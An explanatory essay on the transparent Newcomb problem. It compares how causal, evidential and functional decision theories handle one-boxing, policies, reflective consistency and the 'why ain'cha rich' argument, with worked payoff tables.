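# Taking one box when both are transparent: the search for a decision theory that keeps to one-boxing after seeing the million

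## What is the transparent Newcomb problem, and what would solve it?

The transparent Newcomb problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose given its beliefs and desires. An agent sees a million dollars in one transparent box and a thousand in another, and may take one or both. The agent knows that a reliable predictor put the million there only if it expected the agent would leave the thousand. Taking both boxes pays a thousand dollars more, but agents who would take both rarely get to see the million. An agent that follows either of the two standard theories of rational choice, causal or evidential decision theory, takes both. Some philosophers and computer scientists have looked for a theory on which it would be rational to leave the thousand.

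### From an opaque box to a transparent one

The transparent Newcomb problem is a variant of Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*. In the original problem, box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor that has been right 99% of the time put the million in B if and only if it predicted that the agent would take only B. Nothing the agent does now will change what is in B. The agent can take only B (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing).

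In the transparent Newcomb problem, box B is transparent as well as box A. In the version Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) give in *Functional Decision Theory*, the predictor put the million in B if and only if it predicted that the agent would leave A behind on seeing that both boxes are full. The agent sees that both are full and must decide whether to leave the thousand in A.

*Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene, 2018) traces the transparent Newcomb problem to *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper, 1978). Gibbard and Harper's version keeps one box opaque, but the subject takes its contents and learns what they are before deciding whether to take the thousand. They used the case to argue that a predictor can reward irrational people richly. Yudkowsky and Soares instead credit Drescher, who defended one-boxing in the transparent problem in *Good and Real*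 (2006).

A few terms are needed before anyone can work out what the choices are worth. The utility of an outcome is a number for how much the agent values it, and throughout this problem one dollar counts as one unit. The expected utility of an act is an average over its possible outcomes, in which each outcome counts in proportion to its probability:

EU(act) = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome, supposing the act) × (utility of the outcome)

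The standard theories differ only in how they interpret "supposing the act". Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, leaves a placeholder at this point in the formula and fills it in differently to get each theory. Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the ordinary conditional probability of the outcome given that the agent performs the act. Causal decision theory (CDT) uses the probability the outcome would have if the agent brought the act about, with everything the act does not cause held fixed.

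EDT and CDT recommend different choices in the opaque problem. On EDT, one-boxing is strong evidence that B is full, so its expected value is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Two-boxing is evidence that B is empty, so its expected value is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. A follower of EDT therefore one-boxes. On CDT, the choice has no effect on the contents of B, so the agent uses the same probability p that B is full for both acts. The essay *Can you control the past?* uses p = 1% and gets $10,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. With p at 90%, the values would be $900,000 and $901,000. Two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead whatever p is, so a follower of CDT two-boxes.

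The transparent problem adds an observation. The standard way to take account of an observation is conditioning, also known as updating: the agent replaces each of its probabilities by the probability given what it has observed, where

P(H given E) = P(H and E) / P(E)

The probabilities before an observation are the prior, and those after it are the posterior. Suppose an agent gives even odds that it is the kind that would one-box on seeing B full. If the predictor fills B with probability 0.99 for that kind of agent and 0.01 for the other, the prior probability of a full box is 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5. After the agent sees that B is full, the posterior probability of a full box is 1, and the probability that the agent is the one-boxing kind rises from 0.5 to 0.495/0.5 = 0.99.

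Once the agent sees the million in B, though, the evidential and causal formulas both give one-boxing a value of $1,000,000 and two-boxing a value of $1,001,000. So EDT, which recommends one-boxing when B is opaque, now recommends two-boxing, as CDT does.

The last term, policy, means a rule that assigns an act to each possible observation. In the opaque problem, the agent sees nothing relevant before it chooses, so a policy amounts to a single act. In the transparent problem, there are two possible observations (B full, B empty) and two possible acts for each, so there are four policies.

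### What exactly does the predictor predict?

In the transparent problem, the predictor can't follow the original rule, filling B if and only if the agent will one-box, for every agent. Arbital's *Transparent Newcomb's Problem* gives the example of an agent that two-boxes on seeing B full and one-boxes on seeing B empty. If the predictor fills B, this agent two-boxes, so B should have been empty. If the predictor leaves B empty, the agent one-boxes, so B should have been full. More computing power wouldn't help, because no prediction would be correct.

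An agent with the reverse habit, one-boxing on seeing B full and two-boxing on seeing B empty, raises a different difficulty. The predictor will be right whether it fills B or leaves it empty, and the rule doesn't settle which it does. This matters more than the case of the contrary agent because the reverse habit is sensible, and a problem that doesn't specify what happens to sensible agents is a poor test.

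Drescher's version fixes both defects by changing what the predictor predicts. The predictor considers only what the agent would do on seeing a full box B, and fills B if and only if it predicts that the agent would one-box. Under this rule, called the fill rule here, every policy has exactly one correct prediction. The contrary agent would two-box on seeing a full box, so its box stays empty, and its one-boxing then doesn't contradict the prediction. The agent with the sensible habit would one-box on seeing a full box, so it gets the million.

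One side effect is that the predictor's accuracy can be checked only when B is full, by watching what the agent does. When B is empty, the prediction was about a situation that never came about. In Arbital's version, the predictor's record rests on everyone who has seen a full box so far having one-boxed. Some of the people who saw an empty box were indignant, but judging by the predictor's accuracy in the cases that can be checked, they were probably wrong about what they would have done.

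In a footnote, Meacham repairs the case differently, by barring the contrary agents from playing. He also assumes a stingy predictor, which puts nothing in the box for agents that would make either prediction come true. An agent with the sensible habit of one-boxing when the box is full and two-boxing when it is empty gets the million under Drescher's rule but an empty box under Meacham's. Under Meacham's rule, only an agent that would one-box whatever it saw gets the million.

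Some argue that the agent should leave the thousand even on seeing that box B is empty. They reason that the predictor gives the million to agents who leave box A behind, so an agent who would do so even when B is empty will in fact find B full. This is sound if the predictor fills B according to what the agent would do on seeing it empty. Under Drescher's rule, however, the prediction is only about what the agent would do on seeing B full. Leaving the thousand when B is empty then gains nothing, so it is a mistake. People who disagree about whether to take the thousand may therefore only have different fill rules in mind, and it makes sense to check that before looking for a deeper disagreement.

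Two more stipulations avoid side issues. The first is that the predictor sometimes errs. If it were infallible, the set-up would rule out two-boxing by an agent that saw a full box, so that act would have probability zero. Conditioning on it would mean dividing by zero, and Yudkowsky and Soares's formula for EDT drops any act whose probability is zero. An agent using that formula would one-box only because the formula had excluded the other act, which isn't an interesting reason. With a small error rate, the agent can consider the unlikely but possible case in which it two-boxes and the predictor got it wrong.

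The other is that the agent decides promptly, based only on what is in the boxes. Arbital describes a trick, which it credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Jack LaSota, for an agent that has until the end of the day to decide. The agent resolves to one-box if and only if the stock market closes higher. A full box is then a forecast that the market will rise, and the agent can borrow money and bet on it. That forecast might easily be worth more than a million dollars, but the trick turns the problem into one about how to use an oracle.

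### The four policies

From here on, box B is full with probability 0.99 if the agent would one-box on seeing it full, and with probability 0.01 otherwise. An agent that one-boxes only on seeing B full finds the million 99 times in 100 and leaves with $1,000,000. The other time, the predictor is wrong, B is empty, and the agent takes both boxes and leaves with $1,000. Its expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. An agent that always two-boxes finds B full once in 100 times, so its expected payoff is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. The table gives the expected payoffs of all four policies. Its last column shows their expected payoffs if the predictor, with the same accuracy, instead predicts what the agent would do on seeing B empty.

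| On seeing B full | On seeing B empty | Expected payoff under the fill rule | Expected payoff if the prediction concerns an empty B |
|---|---|---|---|
| one-box | two-box | $990,010 | $10,990 |
| one-box | one-box | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| two-box | two-box | $11,000 | $11,000 |
| two-box | one-box | $10,010 | $990,990 |

Under the fill rule, nearly all of the money depends on the act in front of a full box. The act in front of an empty one changes the total by $10 (a thousand dollars, once in a hundred times) for an agent that one-boxes on full, and by $990 for an agent that doesn't. In the last column, nearly all of the money depends on the act in front of an empty box, and the best policy is the contrary one, which leaves the thousand when B is empty and takes both boxes when B is full. Always one-boxing is the only policy that does well in both columns, though it isn't the best in either.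 It would be the best with Meacham's stingy predictor. If that predictor also errs once in a hundred times, always one-boxing earns $990,000, while one-boxing only on full earns $10,990.

None of this needs a predictor anywhere near 99%. Let q be the accuracy. One-boxing only on full earns

$1,000,000 × q + $1,000 × (1 − q)

and always two-boxing earns

$1,001,000 × (1 − q) + $1,000 × q

The policy of one-boxing only on full earns more on average than always two-boxing when 1,999,000 × q is greater than 1,000,000, or when q is above roughly 50.03%. For an agent that always one-boxes, the threshold is 50.05%. A predictor only slightly better than a coin toss is enough because the million is so much larger than the thousand.

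### The same problem in a desert

The philosopher Derek Parfit described a situation with the same structure as the transparent Newcomb problem but no boxes. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent is dying in the desert when a driver comes by. She will take the agent to the city only if it will withdraw $1,000 from a cash machine there and give it to her. She can't enforce this, but she can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Being left to die is as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000. Once the agent is in the city, standing at the cash machine, should it pay?

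The rescue corresponds to the million in box B, arriving in the city corresponds to seeing that B is full, and paying corresponds to leaving the thousand in box A. The amounts also match. If the driver is equally good at recognizing honest promises, an agent that would pay can expect to lose 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990, and an agent that wouldn't pay can expect to lose $990,000. The difference is $979,010, the same as the difference between one-boxing only when B is full and always two-boxing. Subtracting $1,001,000 from every payoff of those two box policies gives the payoffs in the desert problem. The other two box policies have no counterpart in the desert, because an agent that the driver leaves behind has nothing left to decide.

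The lie detector registers what the agent believes it will do, which predicts payment only if the agent knows itself well enough. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the agent does. Followers of CDT and EDT know that they would not pay once they were safe, so they can't honestly promise to, and the driver leaves them in the desert.

According to Arbital, no decision theory disputes that the two problems have the same structure. Yet many people find it rational to pay the driver, while the most common view of the glass boxes is that one should take both. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that people react differently because one story emphasizes money in plain sight and the other emphasizes death in the desert, and because refusing to pay also means cheating someone who saved your life. To test the same question, the desert story needs an agent that cares about survival and money but not about gratitude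 or promises. If an intuition in favour of paying disappears under this assumption, it was probably about morality.

The term "transparency" can also be confusing. In the transparent Newcomb problem, the boxes are transparent, but Greene notes that Parfit, like David Gauthier and John Broome, uses "transparency" for the fact that others can predict the agent.

### What a solution must deliver

The table of policies ranks them by the prior, before anyone has looked, so it doesn't solve the problem by itself. Once the agent sees a full box, the million is certain on its posterior, and two-boxing is worth exactly $1,000 more. Anyone who thinks the agent should still one-box needs a decision rule that recommends it even after the agent has looked, without changing the agent's beliefs about the boxes.

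A solution must be a general rule that takes the agent's beliefs, its aims and a description of any situation, and returns an act. "Leave the thousand whenever both boxes are transparent" would get the agent the million here, but it would also have the agent leave the thousand when B is empty or when no predictor had been near the boxes. The act should depend on the rule for filling B. Under Drescher's rule, the agent should take both boxes if it sees B empty, but its answer should change if the prediction was instead about what it would do on seeing B empty. The solution also can't rely on the agent having bound itself beforehand, in Meacham's sense of an irrevocable commitment to a future act, because an agent with that option has an extra act available and faces a different problem. Here the agent did nothing in advance and may never have heard of the predictor until it saw the boxes.

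The rule also needs a justification. A rule that one-boxes is easy to write down, and the table shows that agents with such a rule tend to end up richer, but much of the disagreement among philosophers is about whether that makes one-boxing rational. The agent can see the money in both boxes, so it needs a reason to leave behind a thousand dollars that it could take.

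## Why do the standard theories take both boxes, and why would they have chosen otherwise in advance?

An agent that follows CDT and sees the million in box B compares $1,000,000 for taking only B with $1,001,000 for taking both, so it takes both. Taking both was already worth $1,000 more when B was opaque, and seeing the million only raises the probability that B is full to 1.

A follower of EDT ends up comparing the same two numbers, but only after changing its mind. Suppose again that the agent gives even odds to being the kind that one-boxes on seeing B full. Before it looks, it assigns a probability of 0.495 to being the one-boxing kind with B full, 0.495 to being the two-boxing kind with B empty, and 0.005 to each of the two cases where the predictor was wrong. While B is opaque, taking both boxes is very bad news, because it means B is almost certainly empty.

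Seeing the million rules out every possibility in which B is empty. The two that remain are one-boxing with a full box, which had probability 0.495, and two-boxing with a full box, which had probability 0.005. Taking both would still be surprising, since it would mean that the predictor had made one of its rare mistakes. But it would no longer be bad news about money, because B is full either way. EDT recommended one-boxing only because the act was evidence that B was full, and the agent can now see that it is.

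This gives a follower of EDT a reason not to look, and Yudkowsky and Soares point out that such an agent would pay for a blindfold. If the predictor knows about the blindfold and predicts what the agent will do while wearing it, the agent faces the opaque problem again, where it one-boxes and expects $990,000. Without the blindfold it expects $11,000, so it should be willing to pay up to $979,000 for one. A follower of CDT would pay nothing, because it would take both boxes even with the blindfold on.

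### When the predictor can't be wrong

EDT recommends two-boxing here only if the predictor sometimes errs. If it never does, taking both full boxes has probability zero and drops out of the formula, so a follower of EDT takes only the million. If the predictor errs once in a billion cases, the agent takes both boxes on seeing B full, the predictor foresees this, and the agent can expect about $1,000. It's hard to believe that an error rate of one in a billion should make that much difference to what is rational.

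The same trouble can arise without a predictor. As Yudkowsky and Soares recall, Wolfgang Spohn noted in 1977 that an agent following EDT can end up doing anything if it is certain enough that it will. Suppose it must choose between $1 and $100 and is certain it will take the $1. It can't condition on taking the $100, so it takes the $1, and its certainty proves correct. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) make the point about any deterministic world. An agent with a good enough description of such a world gives probability zero to every act except the one it will perform, so it has no alternatives to compare with that act.

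The usual repair is to add a little uncertainty so that every act has a positive probability, but the source of the uncertainty matters. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent that is nearly certain to take the $1 and would take the $100 only if a cosmic ray hit its brain, in which case it would also need a $1,000 hospital check-up. Taking the $100 is therefore evidence of a hit and a net loss of $900, so the agent takes the $1.

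The same could happen in front of the glass boxes. Suppose the predictor is almost perfect, and the agent is sure that it would take both boxes only if a cosmic ray hit it. Two-boxing is then worth $1,001,000 minus the cost of the check-up. If the check-up costs $1,000, the two acts tie, and if it costs more, the agent takes only the million. But it would one-box only to avoid the news that it needs a doctor. Errors by the predictor don't have this side effect, so they are a better stipulation than cosmic rays.

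Meacham mentions another solution in connection with a different problem, which is to treat conditional probability as basic instead of defining it as a ratio. It may then have a value even when the condition has probability zero. An agent could suppose that it takes both full boxes, and would presumably conclude that it gets $1,001,000. EDT would then recommend two-boxing with or without the errors.

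CDT needs none of this, because an agent can suppose that it performs an act without thinking the act possible. But if the predictor is infallible, the agent has to imagine taking two full boxes, which could happen only if the predictor had made a mistake.

### A one-boxer who knows its own character

EDT's different answers in the opaque and transparent problems seem harder to defend if the agent knows itself well. Pruss (2025), in *An instability in Newcomb one-boxing*, considers an agent in the opaque problem that knows it has the character of a one-boxer. Since the predictor is accurate, the agent can infer that B is full. It is then almost in the transparent problem, where Pruss finds it obvious that one should take both. The agent may well predict that it will leave the thousand anyway, but Pruss sees nothing odd in that, since people often foresee that they won't do the rational thing.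 A committed two-boxer doesn't have this problem, because it infers that B is empty, and taking both is still the better choice.

Whether EDT agrees depends on what the predictor responds to. If the predictor responds only to character, an agent certain of its one-boxing character gives B a 99% chance of being full whatever it does, because acting out of character would tell it nothing more about B. One-boxing is then worth $990,000 and two-boxing 0.99 × $1,001,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $991,000, so EDT recommends two-boxing even though B is opaque. Yudkowsky and Soares note that some refinements of EDT, by Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey, recommend two-boxing in Newcomb's problem.

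If the predictor is instead good at foreseeing the act itself, including acts that are out of character, two-boxing is still strong evidence that B is empty, however well the agent knows its own character, and EDT recommends one-boxing. So the argument is less general than Pruss thinks. It does make EDT's combination of answers look fragile, because the agent leaves the thousand only as long as its act is still evidence about B. Learning that B is full doesn't change the choice of an agent that also one-boxes in the transparent problem.

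Pruss says that none of this should be controversial, but Yudkowsky and Soares reject the step from "B is almost certainly full" to "take both". An agent following their theory, FDT, is nearly certain that B is full because it is nearly certain that its decision procedure will lead it to leave the thousand. When it supposes that the procedure gives the other answer, it doesn't assume that B is still almost certainly full.

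Pruss also considers the opposite complaint, that two-boxers have reason to regret their principles when they expect to meet such predictors. He doesn't think this counts for much, because a madman could torture everyone who holds a given correct principle, and they would then have reason to regret holding it. He compares this to an example that Xenophon attributes to Socrates, in which a wise man comes to harm because a tyrant kidnaps him to use him as an adviser. To judge how much the regret matters, we need to know more exactly what a theory's followers would rather have been.

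### Would the theory choose itself?

Brian Skyrms raised the question in 1982, in a passage that Meacham quotes. An agent expects to face a series of decision problems and must choose a method for dealing with them. That choice is itself a decision problem, so the agent can apply a decision theory to it. The theory will recommend itself for some series and a rival for others. This report calls a theory reflectively consistent if it recommends itself when an agent asks in advance which theory to follow. Meacham calls such a theory self-recommending.

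Meacham calls a decision theory self-recommending from a perspective if the comprehensive strategies its followers would carry out are among those the theory ranks highest from that perspective. A perspective is a set of probabilities together with a set of utilities. A comprehensive strategy assigns one of the available acts to every possible decision problem, and a decision problem consists of the agent's present probabilities, its utilities and the available acts.

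No sensible theory passes from every perspective, and Meacham sets aside three kinds of agent for which failure would not count against the theory. The first kind expects to change its beliefs other than by conditioning. For example, an agent may know that a coin has landed heads but expect to forget this before it can bet. EDT may then rank "always bet on heads" above the strategy an EDT follower would use, only because the follower will bet with worse information.

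The definition also excludes agents that expect their utilities to change. Suppose an agent now cares about the happiness of sentient beings but expects to care only about money later. It would now prefer a strategy of promoting happiness for the rest of its life, but this preference is not a criticism of the decision theory it will later use to pursue money.

Finally, the agent must think there is only a negligible chance that it will deviate from the theory. Meacham's example is an alcoholic who likes the local bar but expects to start drinking if she goes. EDT recommends staying at home. But it ranks the strategy "go to the bar and don't drink" above staying at home, because ranking a strategy means assuming she will follow it.

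EDT fails the test in the transparent Newcomb problem even with these agents left out. Before looking at the boxes, a follower of EDT ranks a rival strategy above its own. EDT's strategy is to take both boxes whatever the agent sees, and the agent values this at $979,010 less than taking only B if B is full and both boxes if B is empty. Meacham, who assumes the stingy predictor, compares EDT's strategy with taking only B whatever the agent sees, and also finds that EDT fails.

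None of Meacham's exclusions applies here, because the agent will condition on what it sees, want money throughout, and do exactly what EDT says. Some writers use the term more loosely, as when LessWrong's *Reflective Decision Theory* describes a decision theory that leads an agent to act in ways that don't trigger regret. This looser usage obscures the conflict, since an agent that has just taken $1,001,000 from two full boxes has no reason to regret the act. EDT's choice comes out worse only when the agent compares whole strategies before looking.

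Meacham calls this failure a prima facie reason to look for another theory, which seems about right. We can't expect a theory to pass in every case, because Meacham doesn't exclude agents like Pruss's madman. If the madman can recognize the strategy of any given theory, that theory will fail from the perspective of an agent who expects to meet him. But a predictor who fills a box according to one foreseen choice is a much more ordinary obstacle than a madman who targets a theory.

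### Before or after the prediction

Meacham uses a case with no predictor to show that CDT can fail the test. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, worth 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on to Eve, and offers them to her one after another within two minutes. If she accepts infinitely many, she is expelled from Eden and loses 10. Accepting each piece leaves her better off whatever she does about the others, so a follower of CDT accepts them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. Stopping after the first hundred would have given her almost the whole apple and left her in Eden, so CDT ranks that strategy above its own.

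In the box problem, which theory the agent should adopt depends on whether it chooses before or after the prediction. Before the prediction, its choice can affect what the predictor finds. Becoming an agent that one-boxes on seeing B full causes the predictor to fill B with probability 0.99, so CDT recommends giving up CDT, with the same expected gain of $979,010 as under EDT. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls it uncontroversial that someone who can commit to one-boxing before the prediction should do so, where committing means binding a later self so that it no longer makes a decision.

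After the prediction, the choice of theory can't affect B, even if the agent hasn't looked yet. If p is the probability that B is full, a strategy of one-boxing only on full is worth

$1,000,000 × p + $1,000 × (1 − p)

and a strategy of always two-boxing is worth

$1,001,000 × p + $1,000 × (1 − p)

Always two-boxing is ahead by $1,000 × p, so CDT now recommends following CDT. EDT still doesn't recommend following EDT, because a strategy of one-boxing when the million is visible is evidence of a better outcome, as long as the agent hasn't looked yet and its choice of strategy is evidence about what the predictor foresaw.

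| When the agent chooses how to act on seeing B full | Choice by CDT | Choice by EDT |
|---|---|---|
| before the prediction | take only B | take only B |
| after the prediction, before looking | take both | take only B |
| after seeing that B is full | take both | take both |

Meacham describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor makes her prediction before the agent is born, so a follower of CDT can never influence it. Even if the agent can bind itself to a choice at any time in its life, it takes both boxes and gets only the thousand. CDT is reflectively consistent throughout the agent's life in this problem, so reflective consistency is not enough to get an agent to one-box.

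Meacham gives a matching case for EDT, in which the agent's initial probabilities already take into account what is in the boxes. An agent following EDT then takes both, and there was no earlier time when it expected one-boxing to make it rich. Whether an agent following either theory would have preferred one-boxing in advance therefore depends on how far back its own point of view goes.

### The successor a follower of CDT would build

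If CDT recommends replacing itself, the theory it recommends might solve the problem. Soares and Fallenstein work out what that theory would be. They start with an agent that will be copied and will then play a Prisoner's Dilemma against its copy. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. The agent can rewrite itself before the copying, and each copy can do so again afterwards.

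Before being copied, an agent that follows CDT rewrites itself to cooperate, because both copies will inherit the change and it will get 2 instead of 1. If it misses that chance, neither copy makes the change later. Their goals are the same as before, but the copies are now causally separate, so each treats the other's choice as fixed and defects, even though both will make the same choice.

In general, the successor does whatever would have been best by causal reasoning from the moment of its creation. According to Arbital's *Son of CDT*, the successor one-boxes in Newcomb's problem if the predictor examined the successor itself, but two-boxes if the predictor examined the original agent and worked out what successor it would build. Any agents that the successor builds also treat the moment of the successor's creation as special.

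Suppose a follower of CDT builds its successor on Tuesday, and on Thursday the successor faces two full transparent boxes. The successor takes only the million if the predictor made its prediction on Wednesday, but takes both boxes if the prediction was made on Monday, even though the predictor foresaw everything that would happen on Tuesday. The boxes, the money and the predictor's accuracy may be the same in both cases, so the successor has to know the date of the prediction before it can choose. And because a predictor on Monday foresees that the successor will take both, the box meant for the million will usually be empty.

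A follower of EDT, by contrast, would apply EDT's formula to whole strategies and build a successor that one-boxes on seeing B full, even if the prediction had already happened, as long as the builder hadn't yet seen B. Its choice depends on what the builder already knows rather than on what it can still cause. Soares and Fallenstein say that EDT is unstable for similar reasons.

The date can make a large financial difference. In another of Soares and Fallenstein's cases, a researcher has a copy of a wealthy AI system's original program. The researcher can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the system pays $100 million. The researcher will release it only if confident that the system would pay. Before the researcher decides, the system can rewrite itself. Rewriting itself to refuse would protect it, because the researcher could foresee the change from the original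 program. But by causal reasoning, the rewrite has no effect on what the researcher infers from the copy, and once the virus is out, paying is $50 million cheaper than refusing. So a system that follows CDT leaves itself open to blackmail. On one way of modelling the case, it would even pay $49 million to avoid becoming a system that refuses.

According to Yudkowsky and Soares, some causal decision theorists, including Simon Burgess and James Joyce, accept that rational agents are inconsistent over time in this way. This view is defensible, because the agent could influence the prediction on Monday morning but can't on Thursday, and it isn't obviously a defect to choose differently when one can do less. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a theory that tells its followers to replace it as soon as possible is a poor candidate for the correct theory. Their reply is stronger against CDT in the ordinary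 version of the problem than in Meacham's, where the agent is born after the prediction and CDT never tells it to change.

### Three claims that can't all hold

The conflict between the two points of view comes down to three claims, each of which sounds reasonable alone.

- Only live worlds count: the agent judges an act only by its outcomes in worlds that are still possible after what it has observed.
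- More money is better: the agent prefers whichever outcome has more money in it, and cares about nothing else.
- The best policy decides: the agent does whatever the policy that was best in advance assigns to its observation.

When the agent sees the million, B is full in every live world, so taking both boxes yields $1,000 more in each of them. An agent that counts only live worlds and prefers more money therefore takes both. But the policy that was best in advance is to take only B when it is full, so no agent can satisfy all three claims.

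Defenders of CDT and EDT reject the claim that an agent should follow the best policy, but they need not deny every link between plans and acts. For cases in which the agent learns nothing relevant about the world between steps, Schwarz discusses the principle that if an agent could rationally choose a plan from among all possible plans, the agent could rationally follow it at each step. In the transparent Newcomb problem the agent learns that B is full, so someone could accept the principle for Schwarz's cases and still take both boxes. The case for one-boxing needs the stronger claim that an agent should follow the policy even after learning something that makes another act look better.

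Defenders of resolute choice accept that stronger claim for an agent that has made a plan, so they deny that only live worlds count. They could try to avoid this denial by saying that the agent cares about carrying out its plans. But then the agent no longer prefers whichever outcome has more money, and this changes the problem just as caring about gratitude changes the desert problem.

Updateless theories also deny that only worlds consistent with the agent's evidence count. An agent following such a theory uses its prior probabilities to compare policies, so the outcomes in which B is empty still matter after it has seen that B is full. Meacham's own proposal, cohesive decision theory, belongs to this group because it recommends the act the agent would have bound itself to in advance.

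FDT also gives up the same claim, but in a different way. An agent following FDT considers what would have happened if its decision procedure had given a different output on seeing B full, and concludes that B would probably have been empty. All these theories therefore conflict with Guaranteed Payoffs, the principle that an agent who is certain of what each act yields should take the act that yields most.

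The remaining candidate also counts only live worlds but differs on which worlds are live. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) considers, for the opaque problem, an agent that follows CDT and thinks it may be inside the predictor's simulation. If it is, its choice causes the real box to be filled or left empty, and one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 more than two-boxing. In the transparent problem, such an agent could see a full box and still think the real one might be empty, because the box it sees might be simulated. To one-box for this reason, it would also have to care about money that goes to the agent outside the simulation.

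## Does the greater wealth of one-boxers show that they are rational?

Almost every agent that walks away from the glass boxes with a million dollars is one that was willing to leave the thousand. One-boxers can therefore ask their critics, in a phrase of Gibbard and Harper, "if you're so smart, why ain't you rich?" Philosophers know this as the "why ain'cha rich?" argument. Applied to the transparent problem, it needs four premises:

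- Agents that would one-box on seeing B full can expect much more money than agents that would two-box.
- Both kinds of agent want only money, know the same facts and are equally lucky on average, so the difference in wealth comes from how they decide.
- If one way of deciding can be expected to bring agents more of what they want than another, it is the more rational way to decide.
- An act is rational if the most rational way of deciding recommends it.

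If all four premises are true, it is rational to leave the thousand. Nobody disputes the difference in wealth. Meacham accepts a cautious version of the premise about ways of deciding, on which greater expected wealth is a prima facie reason to favour a theory. The premise about acts gets much less attention, but without it the other three imply nothing about what an agent that already sees the million should do.

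### Did the predictor reward irrationality?

Gibbard and Harper gave the now-standard reply that if someone predicts behaviour well and richly rewards predicted irrationality, irrational people will be rich, but this is no reason to join them. David Lewis defended the same reply in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), writing that by the time he and his fellow two-boxers chose, there was no million for them to take. He said that the predictor "pre-rewards" irrationality, to avoid suggesting that the act causes the reward. Lewis's claim is easy to check when the boxes are transparent, since 99 in 100 two-boxers see that box B is empty and take all the money there is.

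Lewis also asked whether one-boxers must accept this moral or can consistently deny it. According to Meacham, they can deny it. A follower of EDT will say that if a predictor reliably rewards an act in advance, that act is the rational one. So the reply gives defenders of CDT a consistent explanation for being poor, but it gives nobody else a reason to accept it.

Greene points out that people often overstate the reply that the predictor rewards irrationality. The predictor pays agents that it expects to take one box, whether or not they are irrational, and it would pay just as much to an agent that took one box out of superstition. Greene thinks that Gibbard, Harper and Lewis meant only that the act it rewards happens to be irrational. But then defenders of CDT should accept that rational agents can end up worse off, and stop suggesting that the predictor is biased against rationality.

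### The argument turned against EDT

In the opaque problem, followers of EDT end up richer than followers of CDT, which seems to count in favour of EDT. Gibbard and Harper used their transparent case to show that EDT doesn't always have this advantage, because followers of both theories take both boxes there. EDT therefore fails the test of wealth too. The agents who do better take only one box, following a theory that most defenders of EDT would have thought crazy.

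According to Meacham, whether this defence of CDT works depends on a principle suggested by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. On their view, a bad result doesn't count against a theory if it arises only for agents that can't bind themselves. An EDT agent that could bind itself would commit to one-boxing before looking and get rich, so the transparent case would be no objection to EDT. CDT would still have a problem, because even a CDT agent that can bind itself stays poor if the prediction was made before its birth.

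So considerations of wealth favour EDT over CDT only if we accept the principle; otherwise they favour neither. Meacham rejects the principle, as does Greene, on the grounds that a theory's success when agents can bind themselves can't excuse its failure when they can't. Meacham leaves open whether we should then ignore wealth when assessing theories or be dissatisfied with both CDT and EDT.

### Cases in which other agents get rich

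Arntzenius found a case in which followers of CDT can expect to end up richer than followers of EDT. As Meacham describes it, the Yankees and the Red Sox play ten games, and the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each one. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether the bet will win.

A follower of CDT ignores the announcement, because it has no causal bearing on the game. Betting on the Yankees is worth 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70 a game, so after ten games the agent can expect to be $7 ahead. A follower of EDT takes the announcement into account. If it will win, it would rather win $2 than $1, and if it will lose, it would rather lose $1 than $2. So it always bets on the Red Sox and can expect to be $7 behind after ten games.

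A follower of EDT makes the same kind of mistake here as in front of the glass boxes, if it is a mistake. One act pays more given either announcement, just as two-boxing pays more given either content of B, but always choosing that act does worse overall. Before the announcement, even EDT's own formula favours a plan of always betting on the Yankees. Plans that switch teams depending on the announcement aren't available, because for some results of the game the predictor would have nothing true to announce. Arntzenius's case is therefore awkward for anyone who cites wealth in support of EDT, but it isn't a problem for a theory that chooses the best plan in advance, since such a theory recommends betting on the Yankees and leaving the thousand.

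Schwarz's *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* describes a case, Newcomb's Revenge, that is more threatening to one-boxers. Box A again holds $1,000 and box B is opaque. A demon has tried to find out what the agent would do in Newcomb's original problem. The demon has put $1,000,000 in B if the agent would two-box there, and has left B empty if the agent would one-box. Everyone should take both boxes here, and everyone does. But if the demon is right, an agent disposed to two-box in Newcomb's problem gets $1,001,000, while an agent disposed to one-box gets $1,000.

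Schwarz doesn't think Newcomb's Revenge is any more far-fetched than the original problem, so we can't say which disposition is more profitable without knowing how often each problem occurs. If predictors are always right, one-boxing gains $999,000 in Newcomb's problem and costs $1,000,000 in the Revenge. The one-boxing disposition is therefore more profitable only if the original problem makes up more than about 50.03% of these encounters.

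A reader of Schwarz's blog replied that the two are not equally common in real life. People often trust someone because they think that person has good character, but hardly anyone penalizes people for being trustworthy. Schwarz answered that real people also care about integrity, reputation and each other, so everyday dealings may not be Newcomb problems. Even if the reader is right, one-boxing would be the better disposition only in surroundings like ours.

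### Which problems are fair?

Yudkowsky and Soares would exclude Newcomb's Revenge as unfair. A draft of their paper, quoted in Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory*, calls a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what the agent does, or would do, in that very problem. They claim that FDT does at least as well as CDT and EDT in every fair problem. The transparent Newcomb problem seems to be fair under the fill rule, but in Newcomb's Revenge the outcome depends on what the agent would do in a different problem.

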